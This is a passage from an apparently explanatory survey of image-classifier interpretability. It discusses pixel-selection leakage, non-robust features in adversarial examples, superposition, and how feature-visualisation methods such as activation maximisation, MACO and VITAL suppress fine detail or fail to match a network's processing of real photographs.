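Backward selection doesn't meet the condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues. The algorithm decides whether to remove a pixel by running the network on all the remaining pixels, most of which it will later hide. It also tries to preserve the class that the network predicted for the whole image. Suppose a network calls a photograph a ship, and the algorithm removes the brown pixels and keeps the blue ones. The photograph does contain those blue pixels, but the choice to show only them depended on the network's prediction. The positions of the kept pixels could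 also encode the predicted class, since there are about 2²⁸⁸ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and naming one of ten classes takes less than 4 bits.

This is an extension of the argument, because Jethani and colleagues were concerned with selectors that learn a code together with a predictor, and backward selection has no such training. The results of Carter and colleagues nevertheless fit it closely. They trained each type of network on subsets chosen by each of the others, with these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

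| Pixels used in training and testing | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| 5% chosen by a ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 5% chosen by a ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| 5% chosen by a VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Accuracy on the masked images depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels, rather than on which network learned from them. ResNet20 is even more accurate with 5% of the image than with the full image when the more accurate ResNet18 chose the pixels. Carter and colleagues took the good results across architectures as evidence that the subsets contain no patterns specific to one network. It seems more likely that the new networks learned to recover the prediction of the network that chose the pixels from the ones it left visible.

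A network that has learned such a code should do badly on whole images. With standard data augmentation, the networks trained on selected subsets scored between 11% and 14% on whole CIFAR-10 images, while those trained on random subsets scored between 21% and 37%. Carter and colleagues say that whole images are too different from masked ones for a fair test, but the same difference applied to the networks trained on random subsets. Without augmentation, training on random subsets gave higher accuracy for two of the three architectures and lower accuracy for VGG16.

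### What remains of the result

Leakage most undermines the claim that the selected pixels are valid signals in the dataset. A fairer test would be to train a network on random 5% subsets and run it on the selected ones, as EVAL-X does. Carter and colleagues trained such networks but don't report this comparison. Even EVAL-X would not be conclusive. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes film-review explanations designed to encode the prediction in ten words or word fragments, which EVAL-X failed to flag. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, prove that EVAL-X and two older tests can fail to rank explanations that don't encode the prediction above those that do, and propose a new score that ranks them correctly.

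The random subsets are free of leakage, but they support a weaker claim. New networks trained on a random 5% of each image reached 50% to 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 64.5% top-1 accuracy with a random 10%, so careful selection added only about 7 points. Top-5 accuracy was slightly higher with random pixels than with selected ones, at 85.4% against 83.7%. This would be expected if selection conveys the first network's single prediction at the expense of information about other classes. A random tenth of a photograph is a sparse sample of the whole scene, with about as many pixels as a square image 95 pixels wide, so a network that can classify it is probably not using tiny features.

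Criticisms of retraining don't apply to the finding that a network trained on whole images can classify an image with 99% confidence from two dozen scattered pixels, because no retraining was involved. The finding shows that the network can reach a decision from an image that means nothing to a person, but not that it used those pixels to classify the intact photograph. Backward selection tries an enormous number of masks and keeps the ones that keep the network confident, and the resulting images are unlike anything in its training data. Hiding the pixels in the intact photograph would test their role directly, but the prediction might well survive even if they had contributed to it, since other subsets of the photograph's pixels can also be sufficient.

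### Patterns too faint to see

An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person doesn't notice, yet the change makes a network name the wrong class. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these changes often alter patterns that predict the class but that people can't see. Many researchers had previously treated such errors as flaws of the network.

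They define a feature as a function that assigns a number to each image, so the word refers to the measurement of a pattern rather than the pattern itself. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

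A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

To show that non-robust features are real, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. For example, they changed the pixels of a dog photograph slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels. The new network classified them with good accuracy.

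In one version, they picked the new class at random, so the visible content of a photograph gave no information about its label. In another, they picked it by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog was labelled a cat and every cat a deer. A network that learned the visible content would call real dogs cats and fail the test. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and again found that the networks learned something that carried over to ordinary photographs.

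This is better evidence than retraining on selected pixels. The faint changes could also contain a code for the new label, but a code would not help with the test photographs, which have no such changes. So the new network must have learned patterns that also occur in ordinary cat photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set from only the features that a robust network uses. They obtained the robust network by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated during the training process. A network trained in the ordinary way on the new set had some resistance to attack. The separation seems to be incomplete, however. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the "robust" images still contain non-robust features. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 levels, a network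 trained in the ordinary way on these images kept only 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

If networks do use features that mean nothing to a person, an explanation in which everything looks sensible must leave something out. Ilyas and colleagues make this point about methods that force explanations to fit human expectations, and Carter and colleagues make it about their pixel subsets.

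### Features of the data or faults of the network

Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that every adversarial example uses a real feature. Crawford and colleagues call the ones that don't "adversarial bugs" and tried to separate them from the rest. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starts and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the output of the copies. If it did, the attack had probably altered a pattern that any network would learn from the data. Many of the weakest successful attacks were bugs, while most stronger ones used non-robust features.

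The difference also showed when they cropped, flipped, slightly rotated or recoloured the attacked images. Ordinary attacks still produced the attacker's chosen class 95% of the time. Attacks designed not to affect other networks did so 4% of the time, and 86% of their images went back to the original class. By this standard, the pixel subsets of Carter and colleagues look more like bugs than features, since a second ResNet18 could classify only a quarter of them. But the standard was meant for faint changes to whole images, so the comparison is only suggestive.

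*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter condition. If non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose image representations from them alone.

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause inside the network, in superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 class logits from 512 numbers. The directions for the classes cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap. When the network reads out feature j, it gets

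aⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), with i ≠ j

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. The sum is interference from the other features. In ordinary photographs few features are active together, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. Ten features at strength 1, each with an overlap of 0.1, add as much to the reading as feature j itself would at strength 1.

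*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) compared networks that resist attacks with networks that don't. It found about twice as much interference in the vulnerable networks, where adversarial images also activated many interfering features at once. This fits the theory that interference makes networks vulnerable but can't establish it, because adversarial training might reduce interference and vulnerability through separate mechanisms.

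Interference alone doesn't easily explain the relabelling experiment. If the attack exploited only accidental overlaps in one network, a new network trained on the attacked images would learn nothing about ordinary cats. The explanations are compatible if the overlaps are partly due to the data, for example because networks give similar directions to features that often occur together. Accidental overlaps could then account for the bugs that Crawford and colleagues found. The distinction matters when looking for small image features because, of the two, only non-robust features are patterns in photographs that an explanation ought to show.

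### Why a non-robust feature need not be small

Some non-robust features may be tiny details, but the definition doesn't limit their width. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small, highly predictive parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. It also allows for patterns with no visible meaning.

Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes the attacker may make. In most of these experiments, the attacker may change every colour value in the image, but only by a few levels out of 255. The bird's red spot is small, but turning it brown would take a change of many levels, so it is a robust feature. A faint tint over the whole photograph is non-robust because an attacker could easily remove it. If the attacker could instead repaint any 100 pixels completely, the spot would be non-robust and the tint robust.

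A pattern spread across an image can also be too faint to see and still be very informative. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose that images of one class have a fixed pattern of +1 and −1 levels added to these values, and images of the other class have the reverse. If the values otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 levels, any single value is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But a network that adds up all 3,072 with the right signs could do so more than 99% of the time. An attacker could reverse the pattern by changing every value by two levels.

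Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to have similar values, so there is usually little contrast at the highest spatial frequencies, and a faint, rapidly alternating pattern would stand out more clearly than a faint tint. This is a reason to expect some non-robust features to be fine-grained. Such features need not be small, because a fine checkerboard can cover the whole photograph.

In practice, networks seem to depend on high frequencies more for some kinds of images than for others. Wang and colleagues' results on 64-pixel images are consistent with a modest dependence for ImageNet as a whole, while Burgert and colleagues' smoothing tests suggest a greater dependence for satellite images.

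Carter and colleagues also blanked a random fifth of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 image, in both training and testing, which disrupts any pattern that depends on exact differences between neighbouring pixels. ResNet18's accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 94.2% on clean images, and rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with noise, blur and similar damage. The standard network had apparently been using fine patterns that it could mostly do without. The masked images that keep only 5% of the pixels, by contrast, add fine detail, because an isolated pixel on a uniform background contains high frequencies as strongly as low ones. Some of the networks' confidence in these images may therefore be a response to the sharp dots that the mask created.

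## Does feature visualisation remove the fine detail it ought to show?

Networks use some patterns that are too faint or too fine for a person to notice, as the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed. Feature visualisation can exaggerate a faint pattern until it becomes visible. But the plain method produces images full of fine noise, and nearly every practical version suppresses that noise, which could also remove fine patterns that the network uses.

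### Climbing the gradient

The usual method is activation maximisation. Let a(x) be the activation of the chosen unit for an image x, R(x) a penalty that is large for unnatural images, and λ the weight of the penalty. The visualisation is the image

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − λR(x)]

The algorithm approaches it in small steps:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network and compute a(x) − λR(x).
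3. Compute the derivative of this value with respect to every pixel value.
4. Change each pixel value slightly in the direction that raises it.
5. Repeat from step 2, usually hundreds or thousands of times.

If the unit is a channel, a(x) combines the channel's values at all positions. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) applies the same procedure to a ViT by treating one of the numbers in each token as a channel and combining its values over all the tokens.

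With no penalty, the result is mostly high-frequency noise, although *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that a long run also brings out some of what the unit detects. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes similar patterns, compares them to adversarial examples, and suppresses them with random transformations, a remedy from the 2017 article.

### Where the noise comes from

Some of the noise comes from the way derivatives pass backwards through a CNN. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces it to filters whose positions overlap unevenly. Along a row of pixels, a filter three pixels wide with a stride of 2 covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it covers pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixel 4 only once. If all the weights are equal and every output counts equally, the derivative at pixel 3 is twice that at pixel 4. In two dimensions the difference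 can reach a factor of four, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern. Several such layers can produce patterns at several scales.

Max pooling (keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood) also makes the gradient patchy, because every other value receives a derivative of zero. Odena and colleagues believe this causes the less regular part of the noise. Gradient ascent then repeatedly adds these patterns to the image.

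Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the effect by following the gradient backwards through ResNet-50. They found a jump in high-frequency content at each max pooling operation. The same jumps appeared in an untrained ResNet-50, which has learned no features. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling, which spreads the derivative evenly, the gradient contained less high-frequency content. They studied gradients for attribution, but activation maximisation uses the same kind of gradient. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still gives pooling as the likely reason that gradient-based attribution performs poorly on CNNs.

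Calling these patterns artefacts can be misleading, because the derivatives are correct and the unit does respond more to some pixels than to their neighbours. The patterns are artefacts in the sense that this sensitivity comes from the arrangement of the layers and not from anything the network learned about images.

Taking a gradient may also contribute. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that it amplifies high frequencies and that averaging over random changes to the input reduces them. Here frequency means how rapidly the output fluctuates as pixel values change, not how rapidly brightness varies across the image. A small, steep bump in the unit's response can therefore steer the ascent, even though a slight change to the image would make the bump irrelevant.

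### What each remedy suppresses

The most direct remedy for noise is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Total variation, a common penalty, sums the sizes of these differences. A square spot 10 pixels wide that differs from its surroundings by c levels has 40 pixel pairs along its edge, so it adds 40c to the penalty, or 0.4c for each pixel of its area. A square 100 pixels wide adds only 0.04c per pixel. The penalty suppresses noise because almost every pixel in noise differs from its neighbours, but it also penalises small features heavily for their size. The bird's red spot would appear only if it raised the unit's activation enough to outweigh the penalty on its edge.

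Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. *Feature Visualization* shows that this is equivalent to penalising each spatial frequency, with heavier penalties for higher frequencies. If each blur leaves a fine pattern with 95% of its contrast, 100 blurs leave less than 1%, unless the gradient keeps rebuilding the pattern. Some researchers use a bilateral filter instead, which mainly removes faint texture.

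Other penalties suppress different image content. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) penalises the strength of all spatial frequencies, and also pixel brightness, to get dark backgrounds. A brightness penalty discourages large bright areas but penalises a small bright dot very little.

Random transformations constrain the image without a penalty term. Before each step, the algorithm shifts, scales or rotates the image, so the ascent favours patterns that excite the unit on average over these versions. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, scaling by up to 5%, rotation by up to 5 degrees and a second shift of up to 8 pixels. These change the width of a 10-pixel spot by at most half a pixel. Stripes that repeat every two pixels are disrupted much more, because a 5% enlargement puts them half a cycle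 out of step with the original after 20 pixels. Transformations therefore suppress content that depends on exact position, spacing or angle, whatever its size.

A Fourier basis changes how the algorithm moves through the space of images. The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies, and the algorithm adjusts the coefficients of these waves instead of the pixels:

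x = F⁻¹(w · z)

Here z contains the adjustable coefficients, w multiplies each by a weight that falls as frequency rises, and F⁻¹ turns the result into an image. The weights are modelled on photographs, in which the strength of a wave is roughly proportional to one divided by its frequency. The same change to a coefficient therefore alters the image about a tenth as much at 112 cycles across the image as it does at 11.

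This still allows any image, and fine detail can build up if the gradient consistently points towards it. But that happens slowly, and the algorithm stops after a fixed number of steps (2,560 in the article). *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the Fourier basis only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. With all other remedies turned off, the Fourier basis seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

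Learned image priors restrict the search most. Typically, the search covers only images that a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images, can make. This removes any pattern the generator cannot produce. It can also add detail, as when a generator trained on bird photographs puts a red spot on the throat because such birds often have one, even if the classifier ignores it. *Feature Visualization* notes that learned priors give the most photorealistic visualisations, but that it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study.

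### A pattern that works at only one alignment

A small calculation shows why random shifts cannot separate artefacts from features. Suppose a unit has a filter two pixels wide, with weights +1 and −1 and a stride of 2. It subtracts the right pixel of each pair from the left and sets negative results to zero, as most CNNs do.

One pattern has fine stripes that alternate between +5 and −5 brightness levels relative to grey. When the +5 pixels fall on the left of each pair, the unit gives 5 − (−5) = 10. After a shift of one pixel, it gives −5 − 5 = −10, which becomes zero. A second pattern darkens from left to right by 7 levels per pixel, so the unit gives 7 at either alignment.

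| | Aligned | Shifted by one pixel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine stripes | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Steady darkening | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Without random shifts, the stripes activate the unit more than the steady darkening does, but random shifts reverse that order. The result is the same whether the filter's weights are an accident of training or photographs contain fine stripes that help the network identify a class.

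The whole network should detect a useful feature at every alignment, since objects in photographs can appear anywhere, but a single unit does not necessarily have to. A second unit with weights −1 and +1 would give 10 for the shifted stripes, and a later layer could add the two outputs. The network would then detect the stripes at both alignments, even though random shifts would suppress them in the visualisation of either unit.

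### Could the discarded noise contain real features?

If unconstrained feature visualisation produces noise, and researchers add constraints until the image makes sense to them, they may be discarding features that the network uses but people cannot recognise. The noise also resembles adversarial examples, some of which exploit non-robust features.

Chris Olah's reply concerns the images in Circuits, a later series of articles on how units in Inception V1 work together. He and his collaborators relied mainly on robustness to shifts, scaling and rotation, and used frequency penalties only sometimes, to improve the images' appearance. They did not use a generator that could have invented the content. For the VGG network, a slight penalty on pixel values was enough to give meaningful images. He also argues that if the noise is just an artefact of strides and pooling, removing it loses nothing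 of interest. *Feature Visualization* says only that strides and pooling seem to be an important part of the cause, and that nobody fully understands why the patterns form.

The untrained ResNet-50 is good evidence that part of the noise is an artefact. Muzellec and colleagues went further and argued that the high frequencies in the gradient carry no information. They used the gradient to predict how small changes to the input affect a network's output, and found that the predictions were almost as good after they had filtered out the high frequencies. However, the result of such a test depends on which changes it includes. If a change contains only the frequencies that the filter removes, the filtered gradient predicts no effect, however strongly the network responds.

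Other results suggest that strides and pooling cannot be the whole cause. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, ran activation maximisation with no penalties or transformations on ResNet-50s with either ordinary or adversarial training. The images from the ordinarily trained networks mostly looked meaningless, while those from the adversarially trained networks showed easily recognisable features. Both kinds of network have the same strides and pooling, so the difference must come from what they learned.

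Adversarial training discourages accidental sensitivities as well as non-robust features, so a clean visualisation of a robust network cannot show which of the two produced the noise in an ordinary network's visualisation. Engstrom and colleagues warn that regularising the images may suppress useful features.

The differences between architectures do not fit the simple explanation either. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the Fourier method to visualise the 1,000 class logits of a ViT. On average, the images had far more high-frequency content than photographs, even though a standard ViT has no max pooling and its patches do not overlap. The researchers did not find this excess in VGG, which uses max pooling repeatedly.

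Several experiments could help to decide the matter:

- Researchers could retrain a CNN with average pooling and evenly overlapping filters, then visualise its units with no remedies. Any noise that remained would need another explanation.
- They could add the fine part of an unregularised class image faintly to photographs and test networks trained from other random starts, including some with different strides. If the logit for the same class rose in all of them, the pattern would probably be a feature of the data.
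- They could filter the pattern out of ordinary photographs and measure the unit's activation. A clear fall, compared with filtering out an equally strong pattern of another kind, would show that the unit had been using it.

The last experiment is the most direct, because a pattern can excite a unit strongly without ever occurring in a photograph.

The relabelling experiment gives a partial answer for class logits, because its faint changes came from the same kind of gradient as class visualisations. Since those changes contained useful patterns, it would be surprising if the noise in class visualisations had none. But the useful share could be small, because visualisations start from noise and push the activation far beyond its normal range.

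### MACO and the fixed amount of detail

Fel and colleagues propose a method called MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation) that controls the noise without a penalty. Each wave in the Fourier transform has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO sets the magnitudes to their average over a collection of photographs such as ImageNet and never changes them. It optimises only the phases:

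φ* = argmax over φ of E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))))]

Here r contains the fixed magnitudes, φ contains the phases, τ is a random transformation, and E is the average over these transformations. MACO needs only two kinds of transformation. One adds noise, and the other crops the image to about a quarter on average and resizes the crop. The choice to optimise phase follows experiments in which people relied more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects.

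MACO fixes how much fine detail the whole image contains, rather than blurring it away. A checkerboard can be only as strong as its spatial frequency is in the average photograph, which is very faint. The image must also contain average amounts of every other frequency, so it cannot be, for example, a red spot on a plain background, even if the unit responds only to the spot. It also cannot put most of its contrast into one frequency, as a picture of regular stripes would.

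The algorithm therefore has to put unneeded contrast somewhere. To help people ignore it, MACO makes the image transparent where the gradients were small during optimisation. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualisation might have to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

Fixing the magnitudes is not enough to prevent unnatural patterns that strongly excite the network, evidently because the phases can still vary. On FlexiViT, a type of ViT, full MACO reached a logit of 5.1. The logit rose to 8.2 without the transparency map and random crops, and to 11.7 when the added noise was also removed, while the images became less like photographs. For the older Fourier method, removing the transformations raised the logit from 3.2 to 12.4. In both methods, the transformations rule out the images that excite the unit most, but these figures do not show whether those images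 excite it through artefacts or features.

By other measures, MACO improves on the Fourier method. Six other classifiers assigned the images MACO made for a ResNet to the intended class 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier images. In another test, 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and chose which would activate a unit more. Those who had seen MACO images did better than those who had seen Fourier images. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than participants who had seen no visualisation.

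### Matching the statistics of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the distribution of activations in real photographs instead of maximising the activation. It records how strongly each channel responds across each photograph in a set, such as examples of a class, then adjusts an artificial image until its channels show a similar distribution of values. To compare two distributions, it sorts the values in each, pairs them from largest to smallest, and adds up the squared differences. It also keeps mild penalties on total variation and pixel values.

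They tested whether the network itself assigned each class visualisation to the right class, and whether CLIP did so too:

| Images | ResNet-50: same network | ResNet-50: CLIP | ViT-L/16: same network | ViT-L/16: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 64.8% |
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |

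In a study with 58 participants, VITAL's images also got higher ratings, and people's descriptions of them were closer to the true class. But the VITAL paper's scores for MACO are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Fel and colleagues reported that other networks recognised at least 82% of their ResNet images, while in the VITAL paper the network that produced the MACO images recognised only 29% of them. The two papers used different versions of ResNet-50, but a gap this large suggests that the results also depend heavily on settings.

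High recognition scores do not show that a method preserves the detail the network uses. VITAL copies the statistics of photographs, so it tends to reproduce whatever the photographs have in common. Its images of a tench could include the fingers of the person holding the fish, even if the network ignored them. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem for units inside the network by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. But the weights come from an attribution method, so any mistakes in them carry over to the visualisation.

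A small feature also has little influence on the comparison. The first block of ResNet-50 produces 3,136 values per channel, arranged in a 56 by 56 map. A spot 10 pixels wide would cover about six of them. Unless those six values were extreme, VITAL could leave out the spot and still match the distribution closely. It could also put the spot in the wrong place and still match, because sorting discards position.

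### Optimising at several resolutions at once

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) still uses gradient ascent, but builds the image from components of different sizes, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224. The method enlarges all the components to full size, adds them up and optimises them together. The target is usually a CLIP embedding, the list of numbers CLIP uses to represent a caption or an image.

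The method favours coarse patterns because more components can contribute to them. If it uses every size from 1 to 224, about 200 components are fine enough to represent a pattern of 11 cycles across the image, but only the largest can represent one at the limit of 112 cycles. As with the Fourier basis, fine detail can still develop, but more slowly. In the example that Fort and Whitaker analyse, power falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency, as it does in photographs.

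Optimising the pixels directly produced noise-like patterns. Adding transformations and several CLIP models gave some structure, but only the full method produced coherent pictures. It still relied on random shifts of up to 56 pixels and on added noise, so it too tends to suppress anything that depends on exact alignment. The evidence is mainly example pictures, without scores like those reported for MACO and VITAL.

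Citing Ilyas and colleagues, Fort and Whitaker say that natural-looking and adversarial images are both genuinely predictive of the embedding, and that their method steers towards the natural-looking ones. In avoiding the noise, they are choosing which of the network's patterns to show, not claiming that the noise is meaningless.

They also reconstructed photographs from their embeddings, which contain only 512 numbers. Two reconstructions of the same photograph matched in their main contents and style but differed in fine detail. A sharp detail in a single visualisation may therefore be one of many that would fit the target equally well. Repeating the optimisation from different starting points would help identify such details, but it could not recover details that the method always suppresses.

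## Do feature visualisations match how a network handles real photographs?

Every method in the last section produces an artificial image, but researchers make these images to learn how a network handles photographs. They can check the connection by running a visualisation through the network and comparing the activations it produces with those produced by photographs. They can also show visualisations to people and measure how well those people can then predict a unit's response to photographs. Both checks have given mostly discouraging results, though these matter more for some uses of visualisations than for others.

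### Comparing activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) reasoned that photographs of one class should activate many of the same units throughout a network because they share features. Photographs of cats, for example, tend to contain paws. A good visualisation of the "cat" logit should therefore activate many of the units that cat photographs activate. The researchers tested this on the last layer of Inception V1, where each unit stands for a known class, so it is clear what its visualisation should show.

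For each earlier layer, they compared the activations for two images using Spearman's rank correlation. This puts the layer's values for each image in order of size and measures how well the two orders agree. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give 0. They compared photographs of the same class (s_same), photographs of different classes (s_diff), and photographs with visualisations of the same class (s_vis), and then rescaled the result:

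score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Suppose that in some layer the activations for two cat photographs correlate at 0.30, those for a cat photograph and a pizza photograph at 0.20, and those for a cat photograph and a cat visualisation at 0.22. The score is (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.2. It would be 1 if visualisations were as similar to photographs of their class as those photographs are to one another, and 0 if they were no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are.

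The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a cat visualisation was about as similar to a cat photograph as a pizza photograph was. It rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern, and Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

The test covered one network and one visualisation method, the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization*. Comparing photographs of all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the test used ten random classes, ten visualisations of each, and only a sample of the possible comparisons. The score was low across so many layers that the small sample is probably not the main limitation.

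A more serious problem is that the correlation compares values position by position. The network's largest layer has 802,816 values, from 64 channels with 12,544 positions each. If a visualisation has an ear at the top left and a photograph has one in the middle, the two ears raise different values and the correlation misses the match. The rescaling partly allows for this, because pairs of photographs have the same problem. But photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, with sky above and ground below, while visualisations often repeat parts of an object all over the frame. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the mismatch is due to layout.

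A perfect visualisation might also score below 1, because photographs of a class often share a background as well as an object, and an optimised image is meant to leave out whatever doesn't drive the unit. A visualisation of a cow might omit the grass, for example. Missing backgrounds wouldn't explain a score near 0 in the middle layers, however.

### Does it matter if the fine detail differs?

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in its low-level features. A line drawing of a cat has different edges and textures from a photograph, but it still shows a cat. They object mainly to the mismatch in the middle layers, some of which *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to parts of objects. In those layers, a visualisation of a cat ought to match photographs of cats.

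The early layers matter more for small features than this concession suggests. Their receptive fields are narrow, and they are where a CNN first detects a 10-pixel spot or the fine barring on a feather. If a visualisation's early-layer activations are no closer to those of a photograph of its class than any other photograph's are, its fine detail is poor evidence of the fine detail that the network uses, even if it shows the right object. The regularisers probably cause some of the difference in activations between visualisations and photographs.

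A better method might pass the check and still be unreliable. A photograph that strongly activates a unit passes automatically, because the network processes it as a photograph. But if the photograph shows a dog with a tennis ball, it doesn't reveal whether the unit responds to the dog or the ball. Two images can also produce similar activations in a late layer even when earlier layers process them differently.

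Passing this test would mean even less for a method like VITAL, which is designed to imitate the activations of photographs. Görgün and colleagues compared visualisations of five dog breeds with photographs, using activations in the next-to-last layer. The Fourier images collapsed to a single point, away from all the photographs, whereas VITAL's images fell in the middle of the right breed's cluster. This confirms that the optimisation achieved its aim, but is not independent evidence that the images show what drives the network's decision.

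### What the extremes of a function reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about any method that describes a unit by the images that activate it most and least. Suppose two units respond to the redness of a bird's throat spot, where 0 is plain and 1 is fully red:

| Redness of the spot | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |

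Both units respond least to a plain throat and most to a fully red one, so their visualisations are identical. But they respond differently to every shade in between. For a half-red spot, unit A's response is close to its minimum and unit B's is close to its maximum.

The proof uses a sharper contrast. One function stays at its minimum until halfway, while the other has already reached its maximum by then. At the halfway point x, the two differ by their full range, so any single prediction p must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them:

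max(|f₁(x) − p|, |f₂(x) − p|) ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

According to the theorem, no rule for predicting a response from visualisations can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint between the minimum and maximum values. Anyone who knows those two values can make that guess without looking at the images. No rule can even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

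This holds for neural networks in general, including trained ones. It also holds for functions made of straight pieces and for functions that only rise or only fall. For convex (bowl-shaped) functions, the unavoidable error is at least a quarter of the range. Prediction is certain for constant functions and for affine functions of one variable (straight lines), because two points determine a line.

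Adding a second variable is enough to break the guarantee for affine functions. Let x be the redness of the throat spot and y the strength of a wing bar, both between 0 and 1, and take two more units:

C = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − y)

D = 0.1x + 0.9(1 − y)

C and D both respond most to a red throat without a wing bar and least to a plain throat with one. For a bird with both markings, C gives 0.9 and D gives 0.1. Their visualisations would show the same red spot, although D hardly uses it. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could help for affine functions. With a suitable penalty, each marking would appear in proportion to its weight, so the spot would be strong in C's visualisation and faint in D's.

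Functions that change slowly are predictable in a weaker sense. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

for all pairs of inputs. If L is known and small enough, the extremes can reveal which of them a response is closer to. In the redness example, the response rises by 1 over a distance of 1. The impossibility proof then needs L to be at least 2, and if L is 1, the only possible function is a straight line. Ordinary classifiers are a long way from this, as adversarial examples show.

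The theorem is a worst-case result, so it rules out guaranteed predictions but doesn't show that predictions usually fail. The functions in the proof are simple enough for a network to learn, but Geirhos and colleagues say nobody knows how often training produces them. The theorem also covers every possible image, and nearly all possible images look like noise. A unit could be unpredictable on noise and still respond predictably to photographs.

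The theorem suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and the same researchers tested this on 84 units of Inception V1. They started from photographs that strongly activated each unit and raised the activation further by gradient ascent. People found units easier to interpret when the gradient kept nearly the same direction over the first steps (rank correlation 0.36). The correlation weakened when the researchers included all 512 steps, and a second measure of how straight the path was did not correlate with interpretability, so this is only tentative support.

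Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations without changing its behaviour on photographs, so visualisations are weak evidence for an outside auditor.

### Can people predict which photograph a unit prefers?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict a channel's activations from reference images. Participants saw references for one channel of Inception V1, which were either visualisations made by the Fourier method or photographs that produced extreme activations. They then saw two new photographs, one that activated the channel strongly and one that activated it weakly, and had to choose the one with the strong activation.

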